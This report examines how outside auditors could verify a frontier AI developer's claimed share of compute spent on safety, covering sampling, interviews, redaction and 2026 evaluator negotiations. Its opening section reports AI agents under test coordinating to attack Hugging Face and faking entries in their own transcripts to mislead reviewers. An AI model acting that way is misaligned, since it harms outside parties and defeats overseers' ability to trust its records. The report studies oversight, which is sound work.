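The outside review of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much reviewers can miss when their records are incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack. The reviewers, from METR and Redwood Research, relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board and on transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

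OpenAI had planned for the reviewers to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and received about 200 others, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the reviewers said they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August.

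After that visit, they reported testing whether the transcripts were complete. They had drawn 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and had searched the transcripts for the agent behind each one. They found the agent in only 3 of the 15 cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

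For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. This time it selected them by searching for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers repeated their test with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and believed they had found the source of six more. They concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so they concluded that the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

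The fuller set changed the findings. The reviewers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, but it was an agent's name. They also found that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts at least 96 times. They would have missed this if the review had ended after two days.

The review contains no evidence that OpenAI held transcripts back to mislead anyone, and OpenAI's own staff were still working out what had happened. But the test would also work against a dishonest developer, unless the developer had altered the outside record too. A spending auditor could draw 100 random jobs from a cloud bill and look for them in the developer's list. If exactly one was missing, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the list omitted less than 5% of the jobs on the bill.

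### Choosing and tracing the sample

A developer may ask to approve the auditor's sample, or want a week's notice so that staff can check the files for secrets. Either would give the developer time to prepare. Once the developer has deposited a hash of the file list with a law firm, the auditor can instead choose entries using a number that neither side could predict, such as the next day's lottery draw.

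For compute records, the auditor should sample hours rather than projects. The auditor lines up all 100 million accelerator-hours in the order of the list, uses the lottery number to choose a starting point within the first million, and takes every millionth hour from there, for a total of 100 picks. Financial auditors often sample sums of money the same way because it ensures that they examine the largest items.

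Every project of a million hours or more is certain to be selected, and P-117, with 5 million, will be selected five times. A project of 100,000 hours has a one-in-ten chance of being selected. If the developer had mislabelled fifty projects of that size and the list were in random order, the chance of missing all fifty would be about 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

The auditor traces each selected project to its original proposal and the raw job log. If the developer refuses to open a file, the auditor should not replace it with another, because the developer could then refuse unfavorable files until only favorable ones remained. The auditor should record the refusal and add the project's hours to a separate total for withheld projects.

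Some refusals have a partial remedy. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the material with only part of the auditing team. One screened specialist's answer would be weaker evidence than a file two auditors had read, but much better than no evidence.

### Interviews without a minder

Interviews help the auditor check whether a project's label matches the work. An engineer's remark that "the product team ran the meetings" may reveal more than the project's proposal does, but engineers are less likely to say this in front of a manager.

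Developers want some control over these conversations because an employee could accidentally reveal a secret. Reuters reported in October 2026 that measures under discussion at Anthropic and OpenAI included having employees observe embedded evaluators at work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI will also choose which of its staff Apollo Research can speak to. In the Hugging Face review, by contrast, reviewers spoke in some depth with nine researchers and found many of them forthcoming. But those researchers were explaining an incident that OpenAI had already admitted, which is easier than contradicting a claim their employer still makes.

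For a spending audit, the auditor should choose interviewees from the coded staff list and see them alone. If the developer insists on an observer, an outside lawyer who has promised not to report who said what would do less harm than a manager. The auditor can also protect staff by interviewing more people than necessary. If the auditor saw 20 people from eight projects, managers would find it harder to tell that only P-117 was in doubt.

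Any interview that a manager attended should count for less, and the working papers should say who was present.

### Notes that can't leave the building

Under international and US auditing standards, working papers must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their conclusions. This is almost impossible if the auditors cannot take their notes with them, because they would have to write their conclusions from memory and nobody could check them later.

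METR's reviewers had some of this trouble even though OpenAI sent them their unfinished draft and supporting material after the first visit. They had seen many similar examples of agents accidentally setting off their own traps, but did not collect them before leaving. When they later added an account of one agent pressuring another, they couldn't check the wording of a message against the transcript. Their list of searches from the first visit ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall".

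The parties could divide the working papers into an index and copies of the documents. The index would leave with the auditor after an outside lawyer had checked it for secrets. It would list each entry's code, the test, the result and the hash of the document that the auditor read. An entry for P-117 might read: "The proposal was approved in the first quarter. The safety team requested the run, and the product team was named as a user. Both readers classified it as shared work." The copies would stay in the building in a sealed, encrypted file to which the developer had no key.

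The developer would have to keep the file for as long as the auditors kept the index, and admit a second auditor who needed to check the work. The hashes would show whether anyone had changed a document. Before leaving, the auditors could ask a colleague who had not taken part to redo five entries using only the index and the file. If the colleague couldn't reach the same result, the auditors would still have time to fill the gaps.

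### Whose AI model may read the records

The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had six days to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

METR reported that the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the reviewers could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the attackers were running the same model, so the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, although they didn't catch it lying. They still thought they couldn't have reviewed so much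 material in six days without AI.

An auditor reviewing spending might use a model to sort several thousand project descriptions into safety work and other work. A model that relied on each project's stated purpose would be unreliable for proposals written to stress safety in order to get computing time.

If the auditor used the developer's own model, the records would stay inside the company, but the company might be able to see the auditor's questions, and the evidence would be read by a model the company itself had built. Using a rival's model would normally mean sending the records to the rival. The best choice is probably to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the isolated computer in the clean room. Such a model may be less capable than the developer's best model, but sorting short descriptions is much easier than reconstructing a cyberattack, and ordinary database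 software can do the arithmetic.

Auditors should first classify about 100 randomly chosen projects themselves, then check how often the model's classifications match theirs. They should also read the files of all the largest projects, because a single mistake there could change the overall result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. A model could read a withheld file and report only whether it described safety work, but the auditor would have no way to check that answer.

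### Twelve million withheld hours

Suppose the invented developer's auditor has finished tracing the compute records. Of 100 million accelerator-hours, the auditor has traced 18 million to safety and 70 million to other work. The developer has withheld the files for the remaining 12 million. If *x* million of the withheld hours were safety work, then:

safety share = (18 + *x*) ÷ 100, where *x* is between 0 and 12

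The share is therefore between 18% and 30%. The developer claimed at least 20%, so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Opening more files could settle it:

| What the auditor learns about the withheld hours | Possible safety share | Claim of at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% to 30% | Unresolved |
| 2 million were safety work | 20% to 30% | Confirmed |
| 10 million were other work | 18% to 20% | Unresolved |
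| 11 million were other work | 18% to 19% | Refuted |

The developer can confirm the claim by showing that any 2 million of the 12 million withheld hours were safety work, so it can choose which files to open. To refute the claim, the auditor has to show that more than 10 million of those hours were not safety work, which requires seeing almost all of the files.

This difference helps an honest developer, which can keep its most sensitive files closed and still prove its claim with the others. If a developer won't open even 2 million hours' worth of files, readers may reasonably be suspicious, but they should not assume the claim is false, because all the withheld files might describe defences against weapons misuse.

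The difference also helps a dishonest developer. Suppose its true safety share were 9%. It could withhold the files for 11 million hours of product work, which would widen the possible range to 9% to 20%, and the auditor could no longer prove the claim false. The parties should therefore agree in advance that withheld hours count towards the total but not towards safety. In the first example, the auditor would report that the evidence supported a share of at least 18%.

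That figure is accurate only if the total and the labels are correct. If the developer had left 10 million hours of product work off the list, the lower limit would fall to 18 ÷ 110, or about 16%. If the 18 million included all of P-117 and the agreed rule counted only half of a shared project, the traced safety hours would fall to 15.5 million. The developer would then need to prove another 4.5 million hours instead of 2 million.

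### A qualified conclusion or none

Financial auditors have rules for what to do when a client refuses access. One set is in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard. An auditor who learns of a restriction likely to affect the audit opinion must first ask the managers to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to obtain the evidence.

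If no alternative evidence is available, the auditor has to judge how much the missing evidence could matter. If the possible errors are material (large enough to influence readers' decisions) but limited in extent, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are sound "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If the errors could be "pervasive", for example because they might affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, the auditor must withdraw if that is practicable and lawful. Otherwise the auditor disclaims an opinion, stating that the evidence is too weak to support one.

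*ISA (UK and Ireland) 705*, an older edition from the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, adds that an auditor who has almost finished when access is refused may complete what is possible, disclaim an opinion and explain why. The American standard, AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions the client imposes. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

These rules are for financial statements, but ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking other kinds of claim, offers much the same choices. A qualified conclusion would suit the developer's headcount if the auditor had verified 240 of the 250 safety staff and the developer had withheld the files of the other ten. A qualified conclusion on the compute claim, saying that the share was at least 20% "except for" 12 million unexamined hours, would mislead readers because those hours determine whether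 the share reached 20%. The auditor should decline to give a conclusion on the 20% figure and report the range of 18% to 30%.

Some refusals don't affect the conclusion. If the auditor had traced 25 million hours to safety, the share would be at least 25% whatever the withheld files contained, and the auditor could confirm the claim without qualification.

IAASA also requires the auditor's report to give the reasons for the missing evidence. An auditor couldn't do this if a nondisclosure agreement kept the restrictions secret. In a voluntary audit, withdrawing is usually worse for readers than disclaiming an opinion, because an auditor who withdraws may publish nothing. The developer could then hire someone else, and nobody outside would know that the first audit had failed.

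Stating a limitation plainly can also lead to better access. The Hugging Face reviewers twice wrote in drafts that gaps in the records limited their findings, and OpenAI invited them back each time. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure over the attack, and a developer making a routine claim about its spending would have less reason to cooperate.

### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust a finished audit. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company.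 AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

The levels are for audits of safety and security, so they fit a spending audit only loosely. An auditor who read only the developer's coded extract would rely on the developer's word, as at the lower levels. Original files, private interviews and bills from outside suppliers would bring the audit closer to AAL-2. This evidence still couldn't rule out deception, because the developer's own staff describe each project from the day it begins. A spending auditor has one advantage over someone testing a model, because banks and cloud providers hold some of the evidence independently. But some cloud providers have invested heavily in the developers they supply, so their bills don't come from a wholly disinterested source.

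Goyal and colleagues ran experiments in November 2026 to find out how much access an audit needs and whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how far it could see inside an AI model.

The benefit of deeper access depended on the task. When the simulated auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With the larger networks, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The model's outputs already contained the information, so the auditor mainly needed more of them.

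Access mattered most in the experiment on swapped responses, where a developer presents a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made.

In a third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that view. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. But auditors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

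These numbers don't carry over to a spending audit, but the pattern can guide negotiations. Adding up accelerator-hours resembles the first task, so a long list of jobs with little detail is enough. Checking whether P-117 was really safety work is more like detecting a swapped response. Extra log entries can't replace the project's file, because they carry the same label the auditor is trying to test. The poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that an auditor who looks for only one trick, such as moving jobs to a safety code late in the year, may miss others.

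Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could extend their method to documents and logs. Someone could create a year of records for a fictional developer, mislabel some of its projects, and give several teams of accountants and AI researchers different levels of access. Counting the false labels each team found would give developers and auditors better evidence about which restrictions still allow an effective audit.

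## Publishing the findings and settling redactions

When the auditor has tested the records and written a report, only the auditor and the developer have read it. Someone must then decide how much of it to publish. If the auditor can't publish anything, readers still have only the developer's own figure, even if the auditor opened every file. The developer and the auditor should agree on the rules for publication before the work begins, when the developer doesn't yet know whether it will like the result.

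### How much the developer may change

Suppose the invented developer's auditor has concluded that the evidence supports a safety share of at least 18%, while the developer claims 20%. Whether readers ever learn this depends on which of four rules the contract contains:

| Rule | What the developer may remove | Would readers learn the 18% figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | Everything | Only if the developer agrees |
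| Redaction of anything non-public | Any fact that outsiders don't already know | Only if the contract exempts the conclusion |
| Redaction from listed categories | Facts of certain agreed kinds | Yes, unless a category is broad enough to cover it |
| Error correction only | Nothing, though it may point out mistakes | Yes |

A developer with the right to approve a report can usually get it softened without rejecting it, because the auditor knows that refusing a change could mean no report at all. Some contracts give the developer this power without mentioning approval. Reuters saw a contract that can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential information" includes the auditor's own work, as it does in the testing contracts OpenAI has published, the auditor needs permission to publish its conclusion.

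A right to redact anything non-public has the same problem, because the 18% figure is non-public until the report appears. The contract therefore has to state that the developer can't remove the conclusion.

Listing the categories of information that can be redacted gives both sides more certainty. For a spending audit, the list might include the sizes of individual training runs, the names and release dates of unreleased models, research methods, employees' personal details, security weaknesses, legal advice and anything that would help someone make a weapon. A category such as "information about computing" would be too broad because it would cover the safety share itself. The contract should also say that the developer can never redact the conclusion, the definition of safety work, or the limits on what the auditor saw.

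Under the last rule, the developer might show that the auditor had counted P-117 twice, and the auditor would check and decide whether to correct the figure. If they still disagreed, the auditor could print the developer's reply beside the finding. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, often prints an agency's comments in its reports. The rule would suit the headcount, since a total of 250 people reveals little. It is riskier for computing and project records, because an auditor may not realise which detail would help a rival, so listed categories are better for those.

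### Limits on redaction

Even a short list of redaction categories can let a developer hide too much if readers can't see where it has removed information. The auditor should mark each gap with a note such as "size of a training run removed". In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let the participating companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned redactions only where it considered them especially relevant, so readers who found no note couldn't tell whether a company had removed anything.

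The auditor should also say how the missing material affects the conclusion. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR said that the material removed from the report included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a developer to review a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. A spending audit is meant to settle whether a public claim is true, so readers should expect the developer to have less control over the report.

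Without a deadline for comments, a developer could block a report by never finishing its review. The contract might allow 15 working days, after which the auditor could publish with only the disputed passages redacted. Timing matters most when the developer is about to sell shares, because a finding published a month late would reach investors after they had bought them.

An outside arbiter could settle disputes over redactions. The independent specialist who rules on access to files during the audit could take this role, because they have already promised confidentiality. The developer would have to explain who could misuse each disputed passage and how, and the arbiter would read the full text and decide within, say, five days. The published report could then state, for example, that the developer requested 14 redactions and the arbiter upheld nine. This would show readers whether the developer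 had requested too many redactions, without revealing any of its secrets.

These safeguards don't help if the developer can quietly cancel the audit. METR's pilot let any company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide strong accountability. A developer and its auditor should announce the audit at the start and agree that the auditor may disclose publicly if the audit ends early.

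### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators had published reports under loose understandings about editing. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. According to Reuters, the two nonprofits said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

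In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In a public letter the same month, evaluators asked for, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

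In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control than they had suggested in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

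Neither reply really contradicts the report. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all of its talks, so it may have fitted some. OpenAI rejected a right of approval but kept a right of redaction, and how much the two rights differ depends on what counts as confidential under the contract.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. The next day, Anthropic announced a system of three tiers:

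| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may publicly challenge its redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only information in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News. METR can describe what kind of material was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

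The first tier gives evaluators a reason to make their first reports agreeable. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic can fairly answer that a new evaluator may not yet know what is sensitive, but a confidentiality check by an outside lawyer could prevent mistakes without giving Anthropic control over the findings.

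OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed on 16 November. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove secrets but not unwelcome findings. Someone must still decide how to apply those terms when one sentence contains both.

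A developer can also shape a report before redaction by controlling interviews. If it chooses which employees an assessor meets, as Mother Jones reported OpenAI will do with Apollo, it has less need to remove what they say. In a spending audit, the contract should let the auditor report employees' statements without naming them. The developer could ask the auditor to remove a trade secret from a statement, but not an engineer's opinion that P-117 was mostly product work.

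None of the four assessors' agreements is for an audit of spending, and the descriptions of them don't mention an outside arbiter. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can complain publicly, but Anthropic doesn't have to restore the text. A public complaint may work for a well-known evaluator, because journalists would report it, but a small accounting firm would get less attention.

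### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest anyone has come to a public audit of a frontier developer's internal research records. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since fast progress could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone was ready for them.

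METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 140 working days. Tracing 100 entries in the invented developer's records would take about 50 of those days, so a spending auditor with the same staff and time would have about 90 left for interviews, large projects and writing.

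METR's records overlapped with those a spending auditor would need. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they included training compute by area, test scores for internal models, forecasts for future models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. But METR was measuring the pace of research and did not calculate what share of staff or computing went to safety.

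METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reported that different choices in the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

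### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it announced for METR in October. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work had begun well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The assessment therefore shows what the second rule in the table can lead to, but it doesn't test Anthropic's newer terms.

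METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

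METR had also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing or data, that might slow Anthropic's progress over the next year, and found no evidence of significant ones. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to uncutnews.ch, so outsiders particularly need the details to judge its conclusion.

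Anthropic let METR publish some information that looks quite sensitive, including the months in which three unreleased models finished training, under substitute codenames, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could also report that employees using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. An outsider might have expected the training dates to be among the first details redacted. Redaction categories should therefore come from a discussion of what would help a rival, because guesses based on the type of record may hide too much or too little.

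The redactions didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report, and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had an obvious reason to prefer silence, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. METR published a week after its work at the company ended, which suggests that a review for secrets doesn't have to take months.

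The public and private versions of the risk report differed mainly in how they described the amount by which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

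The public sentence was defensible, but it misled most readers. Similarly, a developer that knew it devoted 10.2% of its computing to safety could truthfully claim "more than a tenth", and readers might imagine 15%. An auditor who can publish the figure, or at least a narrow range, can correct that impression.

### The case for redaction

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging, and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If faster progress is dangerous, publishing those details would add to the danger that METR was measuring. He said Anthropic was still considering whether it had struck the right balance and planned to publish its own analysis.

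This is a strong argument for hiding research methods, though it also suits a company that would keep them secret anyway. It applies much less to the share of computing spent on safety. A rival that learned the hypothetical developer's share was 18% would learn nothing about how to train a better model. The argument would be stronger if the report also broke down the other 82% by line of research, because that would show which lines the developer considered promising. However, an auditor checking spending doesn't need to publish that breakdown.

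Attackers are a second concern. A report might reveal that the team protecting model weights had received a tenth of the computing it asked for, or that nobody had worked on a particular safeguard since March. Readers have a legitimate interest in these facts, but someone planning a theft could use them. The auditor could tell the developer immediately and publish the general finding after the developer has fixed the problem. The parties should agree on a publication date in advance, because otherwise the developer could keep the finding secret by leaving the weakness in place.

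Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. Reuters reported that measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This concern is a reason to control who joins the audit team and what they do next. It does little to justify control over the report, because evaluators will still remember what was redacted.

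### The case against it

Heavy redaction leaves the public relying on the evaluator's judgment. According to uncutnews.ch, METR acknowledged that its November assessment required readers to trust its judgment far more than was ideal given the stakes. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about some of them. Outside researchers, who could not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

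Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made a broader argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because the science of how AI might escape human control is so young. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis nobody else can see. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), takes a similar position. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default and, where feasible, enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work.

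Brundage and colleagues are more comfortable with secrecy. They point out that many other industries rely on independent auditors who read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. This works well in accounting, where auditors apply detailed public rules and readers know roughly what "profit" means, but less well where each auditor has to decide what the evidence means.

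In a spending audit, the claim that at least 20% of research compute went to safety is much easier to test than a claim that a model is safe, and most of the calculation is addition. Readers who trust the auditor's arithmetic can accept a total they haven't checked. But the industry has no agreed definition of safety work, so classifying project P-117 requires the kind of judgment that worries Cotra. The auditor should therefore publish the full definition and report shared projects separately, so that readers who disagree with the definition can recalculate the share.

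Critics also argue that a developer that controls an evaluator's access can influence the report without a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Unlike a bank examiner, an evaluator may not be allowed back after a harsh report. METR and Redwood admitted that they worried about deterring developers, which shows how this pressure can work without a threat.

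METR's criticism of Anthropic in November suggests that an evaluator can still criticize a developer it depends on for access. But METR is funded by donations and has a public reputation to protect. An auditor funded by developers' fees would probably find it harder to be as blunt.

A contract can reduce pressure on the auditor, for example by running for three years and requiring the developer to give a public reason for ending it early. The auditor could also deposit a hash of its draft conclusion with the law firm before the developer read it. If a share reported in the draft then changed from 18% to "close to 20%" during the review, the arbiter could compare the two versions and ask why. The developer might have a good reason, such as a cloud bill that the auditor had overlooked. If the developer had only objected to the wording, the auditor could restore the original figure.

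### One finding written two ways

The invented developer's auditor traced 18 million accelerator-hours to safety and 70 million to other work, and the developer withheld the files for the remaining 12 million. Suppose the 18 million includes all 5 million hours of P-117. If the auditor could publish the amounts, the finding might read:

> The developer used 100 million accelerator-hours of research compute during the year. The auditor traced 18 million to safety work. Of these, 13 million went to projects with no other purpose, and 5 million went to P-117, a training run that the product team also used. The auditor traced 70 million hours to other work, including one run of 10 million. The developer did not let the auditor open the files for the remaining 12 million. The safety share was therefore between 18% and 30%, so the auditor can neither confirm nor reject the claim of at least 20%.

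A version that gave only shares could reach the same conclusion:

> The auditor traced 18% of the year's research compute to safety work, with 13% going to projects that had no other purpose and 5% to work that a product team also used. It traced 70% to other work. The developer did not let the auditor open the files for the remaining 12%. The safety share was therefore between 18% and 30%, so the auditor can neither confirm nor reject the claim that it was at least 20%. At the developer's request, the auditor has left out the total number of hours and the sizes of individual projects. The auditor saw these figures for all the work it traced and compared the total with suppliers' bills. Leaving them out does not change the conclusion.

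The second version keeps two kinds of secrecy apart. The auditor knows the total number of hours and is only keeping it from readers. Nobody outside the developer knows what is in the files for the last 12%. A report that described both simply as "confidential" would hide the fact that only the second prevented a firm answer. A table like the one METR published would make this clearer:

| Evidence | Did the auditor see it? | Do readers see it? | Effect on the finding |
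|---|---|---|---|
| Total accelerator-hours | Yes | No | None, but readers must trust the auditor's check of the total |
| Proposal for P-117 | Yes | Only its classification | Decides whether up to 5 points count as safety |
| Files for 12% of the hours | No | No | Decides whether the share reached 20% |

A rival would learn much more from the first version. With the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, P-117's 5 million hours come to about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. With the second version, the rival would have to estimate the developer's total hours from its accounts. An estimate of 80 to 120 million hours would put the shared work at 4 to 6 million hours, or 5.8 to 8.6 × 10^24 operations. The rival also wouldn't know that the work was all one training run.

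If the total is redacted, readers can't compare it with what is publicly known about the developer's chips or tell whether the amount of safety work is growing. If the developer tripled its research compute next year and its safety share fell from 18% to 10%, the compute hours spent on safety would still rise from 18 million to 30 million. The auditor could say whether safety hours had risen or fallen without giving either year's figure.

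The developer might still object that the 5% figure reveals too much about P-117. An arbiter could let the auditor replace it with "between 3% and 7%". Readers who thought only half of a shared project should count would then calculate that the auditor had traced between 14.5% and 16.5% of the computing to safety, instead of 15.5%. They could still see that the developer would have to open more of its withheld files to prove its claim.
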